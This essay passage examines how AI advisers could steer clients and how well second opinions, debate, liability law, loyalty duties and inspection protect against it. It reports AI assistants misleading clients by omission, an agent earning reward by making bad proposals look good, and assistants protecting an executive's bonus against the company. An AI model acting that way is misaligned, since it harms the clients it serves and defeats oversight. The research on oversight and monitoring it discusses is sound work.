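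When AI advisers steer their clients, they are likely to rely more on omission and less on falsehood as the knowledge gap widens. A client can look up a false claim or ask another model about it, but only someone who already knows about a repair will notice that the adviser left it out. The less the client knows relative to the adviser, the more the adviser can omit without being noticed. Language models did state false numbers in the cheap-talk experiments, but each message concerned a single number, so there were no alternatives to leave out. Specialists could test the prediction by reviewing advice that AI systems gave to laypeople and to other specialists, and counting the false statements and missing options. If omissions were no more common in the advice to laypeople, that would count against the prediction.

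A wider knowledge gap is also likely to make a client's approval weaker evidence of quality. Suppose 80 of every 100 proposals are good, and she never rejects a good one. If she can recognise nine bad proposals in ten, she approves 82 proposals, of which 98 percent are good. If the adviser's work becomes so hard to judge that she recognises only one bad proposal in ten, she approves 98, of which 82 percent are good. She now approves more proposals, but an approved proposal is barely more likely to be good than one she hasn't reviewed. A company that counts approvals might wrongly conclude that its AI agent had improved.

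This would matter most if the company also trained the agent on those approvals. The agent is rewarded mainly for good work as long as clients catch most bad proposals, but once they catch few, it can earn as much reward by making bad proposals look good. Christiano describes this gap between a measurable goal and a real one.

Finally, an adviser's clarifying questions probably have more influence on clients who know less, because those clients are less likely to notice what a question leaves out. If so, slanted questions about headphones should mislead beginners more often than experienced buyers, even when both are free to say whatever they like.

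The engineer could use a question in the same way, by asking the mayor whether she would rather leave a damaged bridge as it is or replace the deck. She would truthfully choose the new deck, and anyone who read the conversation later would see an engineer who had asked what she wanted and then done it.

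## Which safeguards for clients carry over to AI advisers?

The mayor who had never heard of the repair could have asked a second engineer, who might have mentioned it. Clients of human experts also rely on liability, legal duties of loyalty, getting the diagnosis and the remedy from different people, and seeing what the expert did. Each safeguard works with human experts only under certain conditions, and AI makes some of those conditions easier to meet and others harder.

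A client can get a second opinion from a language model faster than from a person, almost for free, and without the risk of insulting her first adviser. An assistant from another company probably has different hidden instructions, so it may advise against a product that the first assistant was promoting for a sponsor. But a second opinion corrects mistakes only if the two advisers make different ones and the client can tell who is right when they disagree.

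### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Suppose a client asks two advisers a yes-or-no question, and each is right 90 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, an answer they agree on is right about 99 percent of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always err together, an answer they agree on is right only 93 percent of the time, so the second adviser has told the client very little.

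In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, judge which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* provide as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges, which here is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. A majority vote among the three was right 93 percent of the time, hardly better than the average model.

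*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models.

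*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) reports that pairs of the 38 models tested chose the same wrong answers more often than expected from how often other models chose them. This excess agreement was lower among pairs whose answers to open-ended questions shared fewer patterns. Tieman and Markou measured shared patterns with a file-compression program, which saves more space when two texts have patterns in common. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, excess agreement was 0.167 among the pairs with the most shared patterns and 0.086 among those with the fewest. Similarity in meaning between two models' answers didn't predict whether they made the same mistakes. A client therefore can't pick a good second adviser just by finding one that says something different, but a company that tests models could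 pick one for her.

AI models also share mistakes in professional fields. On questions about Colombian law, models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). On 98 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

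Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 real patient cases, mostly in orthopaedics, and had doctors grade the answers. The systems passed 21 percent of the time. All seven failed the same 11 cases, compared with about six expected if their failures had been unrelated. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, a majority of the systems chose the same wrong option. By contrast, the Zurich dentists who recommended unnecessary fillings often chose different teeth, so a patient who compared two dentists' recommendations would often have noticed that something was wrong.

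The doctors also noted that the systems leaned towards overtreatment, so a patient who asks several assistants about an operation may get the same unnecessary recommendation from each. But Sharma and colleagues chose cases that they expected AI to fail on, so the results are weak evidence of how often models fail on ordinary cases. They invite AI companies to have their models tested on the 28 unpublished cases.

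It is harder to say whether models share more errors than human experts do, since experts may also share errors if they have read the same textbooks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The human figures come from earlier research that used different questions, so the comparison is rough. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) also found that models from six companies tended to fail on the same questions, but the size of the correlation depended on how the answers were graded.

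Agreement among models can still be strong evidence that an answer is right when the models are good at the task. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 hard science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. Two of the six were grading errors. In each of the other four, the models all failed for the same reason, such as following the same convention for reporting a result. Asking more models would not have exposed these mistakes.

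### One adviser or two opponents

When two advisers disagree, the client has to decide which to believe. AI researchers study this problem because they expect to supervise systems that know more than they do. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed "debate", in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge picks one. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

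Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested consultancy and debate on questions about science fiction stories. The models had read the story and could quote it, and a program marked the genuine quotes. The judge, who had not read the story, chose between two possible answers. The consultant argued for the wrong one half the time. Human judges chose the right answer 60 percent of the time without help, 78 percent after consultancy and 88 percent after debate.

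With more persuasive models, judges chose the right answer less often when a single consultant advised them, because a persuasive consultant is good at defending a wrong answer. They chose it more often when two models debated, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. This suggests that an opponent becomes more valuable as AI gets better at persuasion. But a program showed the judges which quotes were genuine, and a patient who asks two assistants about her knee has no such check.

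Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker models as judges and added tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It clearly beat the judge's unaided answer only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, and otherwise it helped a little or not at all.

Both experiments made the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time, which is a harsher test than ordinary advice would be. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. The judge then found right and wrong choices equally convincing. In debate, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice than with a consultant, and slightly worse at accepting a right one.

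Later experiments used topics on which the human judges might already hold false beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The table shows the percentage of human judges' answers that were correct. For the 2024 experiment, "before" means without any help.

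| Subject | Before consultancy | After consultancy | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 60 | 78 | 60 | 88 |
| COVID-19 claims | 61 | 60 | 63 | 70 |
| Unfamiliar science and technology | 51 | 49 | 41 | 58 |

Debate did better each time, but the last gain is less impressive than it looks. The judges chose between two statements, so 58 percent is only a little better than guessing, and the debate group started lower than the consultancy group. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 51 to 58 percent, could easily be due to chance.

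When several people read the debate and cast weighted votes, their accuracy was 65 percent, compared with 46 percent for individuals. Using panels of AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy, even when the panels were larger. In panels of similar models, outnumbered judges were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. In mixed panels, the opposite was true.

A client could hand the judging to another AI, but this works only in some cases. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged it. The criticism helped in three of five combinations of models. In these, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the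 critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge mostly repeated the objections without checking them.

A single criticism brought nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. So a client may get most of the benefit of debate by showing one assistant's advice to another, asking what is wrong with it, and checking the answer. Checking is easier with a programming problem than with a diagnosis, because she can run the program.

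She also has to expect false alarms. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) examined 1,995 false alarms from models reviewing another model's work. About 9 percent seemed to come from the reviewer's own training, and in most of these the reviewer reported that a tool or feature in the work didn't exist. This classification relied on keywords that nobody had validated. Severity ratings were of limited help in identifying false alarms, since reviewers rated 55 percent of them major or critical, compared with 70 percent of the correct findings.

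These experiments don't test the mayor's problem with the bridge. In most of them the judge saw two answers, one of them right, so no adviser could hide the right answer from her. A second adviser who gains from defeating the first has a reason to mention the repair, as a rival official does under multiple advocacy, but he can do so only if he knows about it. Asking one adviser for two options is a poor substitute for a second adviser. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two best answers did much better on questions the model had got right, but no better on those it had got wrong.

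### Who pays when AI advice does harm?

Liability protected clients in the student markets and in Erlei's markets with model experts, but the software enforced it in both. Outside the laboratory, someone has to show that the client suffered harm and that the adviser caused it, and the law has to specify who pays.

In the European Union, the answer will depend largely on the revised Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. The directive treats software, including cloud software, as a product and companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. An injured person doesn't have to show that the company was careless, but Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that she must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect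 caused the damage.

The directive makes this proof easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. This could help someone whose assistant followed hidden instructions, because she could ask the court to make the company disclose them.

But the directive covers only injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data, not money lost through bad advice. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault when the agent injures someone, but not when it loses her money. It also reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear an AI agent's losses. An investor whom an assistant talks into the worse fund therefore has no claim under the directive, though a patient whom it talks out of seeing a doctor may have one.

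Only individuals can claim for a defective product, so a company that follows bad advice can't. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) adds that information, such as an e-book, doesn't count as a product. An AI assistant is software, but it gives users information, so courts may have to decide whether the software or the information was defective.

National parliaments also had to turn the directive into law by the same date. In June 2026 only Hungary had done so, and ten other countries had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Older products stay under the old rules unless the company modifies them substantially, so older AI systems that change often could come under the new rules.

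In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive that would have dealt with some of the remaining gaps. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, writes that other claims now depend on national law, where it can be hard to prove that an AI system malfunctioned and who was responsible. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that by October 2026 members of the European Parliament disagreed about whether to bring such rules back. In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products too, but expects to publish its final report only in late 2027.

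One of the European members who wanted liability rules compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The charger's owner knows that something went wrong and what caused it. But someone who bought the wrong headphones after a slanted question doesn't know she was harmed, and neither does a patient who had an operation she didn't need. Making claims easier to prove doesn't help these people, because they see no reason to sue.

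Liability can still discourage bad advice if the few clients who can prove their case receive enough compensation. Suppose a company earns 100 euros each time its assistant steers a client into a product that costs her 300 euros more than it should, and one victim in 20 can prove it. If each successful claimant receives 300 euros, the company pays an average of 15 euros per victim and keeps 85. Steering stops being profitable only when each successful claim costs the company more than 2,000 euros. Such large payments could also make an AI adviser overcautious, for example by sending everybody with a headache to hospital.

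With AI there may be another way, because an inspector can test the same assistant on thousands of invented clients whose needs he knows. Suppose it recommends the wrong product to 120 of every 1,000 clients when a sponsor pays and to 40 when nobody does. A sponsored company with a million clients has then probably misled about 80,000 of them because of the sponsorship, although no client can prove she was among them. A regulator could fine the company for the total harm. The directive doesn't provide for this, since it compensates people who can prove their own damage. The accuracy of the estimate would also depend on how closely the invented clients resemble real ones.

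### When one system advises and another acts

Separating the diagnosis from the remedy protects a client only if the adviser earns nothing from the remedy. With human experts, the main drawback is that the second expert has to start again. AI systems can avoid much of this repetition, because the system that carries out the remedy can read everything the first one found. For example, a user could ask one company's assistant which flight to take and have another company's agent book it.

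This separation doesn't help the client if the airline also pays the assistant that only advises. Separation can also fail in a less obvious way. In Li's experiment with headphones, slanted questions misled even a recommender that didn't know who the sponsor was. Whoever gathers the information has to be free of commercial interests, because any slant affects everyone who later acts on that information.

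Separating advice from execution also has drawbacks that easier communication doesn't remove. An expert who carries out his own advice finds out whether it was right. A mechanic who opens the gearbox and finds it sound can change his mind. An AI booking agent may likewise discover that the recommended ticket doesn't allow luggage, but if it only has permission to book, it may buy the ticket anyway. Giving it permission to change the plan would make it an adviser again.

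Liability also becomes harder to enforce. The company that gave the advice and the company whose agent carried it out can each blame the other. The Italian MEP Brando Benifei raised the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the many companies behind an AI system when he spoke to Jahangir (2026) for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. A client who splits the job between systems therefore needs a record of what information each one had and what it did.

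### A duty of loyalty

A legal duty to put the client first seems to have improved the annuities that American brokers sold. The duty could have this effect because the law identified who owed it and to whom, and because a broker who broke it risked a lawsuit.

The law professor Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that online companies that collect people's data should owe them duties similar to those of doctors and lawyers. He called such companies "information fiduciaries". The idea fits AI assistants at least as well as the websites he had in mind, because people tell assistants about their illnesses and debts and then ask what to do. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of these companies already owe loyalty to shareholders, and that a company that depends on advertising revenue can't easily put its users first. On this view, the law would have to restrict the business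 model, because adding a duty would change little.

Erlei's work suggests a more direct safeguard. A regulator could set general guidelines for the objective that companies give an AI system and require them to disclose it, even though the regulator can't foresee every piece of advice the system will give. No law can do this with a human adviser, because nobody else can specify his motives. But the experts in Erlei's markets weren't always honest, even when their objective gave weight to others' interests.

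It is also not always clear whom an assistant should be loyal to. Some assistants that reported to a chief executive protected his bonus at the company's expense, and a duty of loyalty to the user could make this worse. A rule for assistants at work would have to specify whether the client is the employee or the employer, and what the assistant owes to other people its advice affects.

Finally, a loyal adviser can still be wrong, as many of the Canadian financial advisers were. Even a loyal model will pass on a common mistake it has learned. If most models have learned the same mistake, a second opinion from another model probably won't correct it.

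### Testing the adviser

Verifiability lets a client confirm only which remedy she received, but an inspector can learn much more about an AI adviser. He can give the model the same case a thousand times without earlier trials affecting later answers. He can also change only the sponsor's name, the size of the commission or the client's wealth, and see whether the advice changes. Undercover researchers tried this with mechanics and doctors, but they had to compare different experts, or the same expert on different days.

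The inspector can also ask the company for the hidden instructions. He can read the notes that many models write while working out an answer, whereas a driver has no way to read what her mechanic was thinking when he recommended the gearbox. In So and Imas's experiment, only the notes showed that one model had considered how to secure the chief executive's bonus.

A client can't use most of this on her own. She can't see the instructions and doesn't have time to run a thousand tests, so she depends on an inspector. As with organic carrots, one inspection can serve every user, as long as the company doesn't change the model or its instructions afterwards.

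Inspectors will probably need AI to read so many answers, but the AI can share the advisers' errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given them too. It also underrated models more accurate than itself. Inspectors therefore need some cases that experts have graded.

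Results can also depend on the format of the test. Sharma and colleagues presented six patient cases to AI systems twice, once with a list of options and once as an open question. In 16 of 42 comparisons, the same system passed one version and failed the other. So a model that passes a multiple-choice examination may still give bad advice to a patient who describes her pain in her own words.

Inspecting a model's written reasoning is useful only if it shows how the model reached its answer and the inspector can follow it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor. An inspector who can't follow the reasoning can still compare the model's advice with and without a sponsor, but must know which sponsors to test for.
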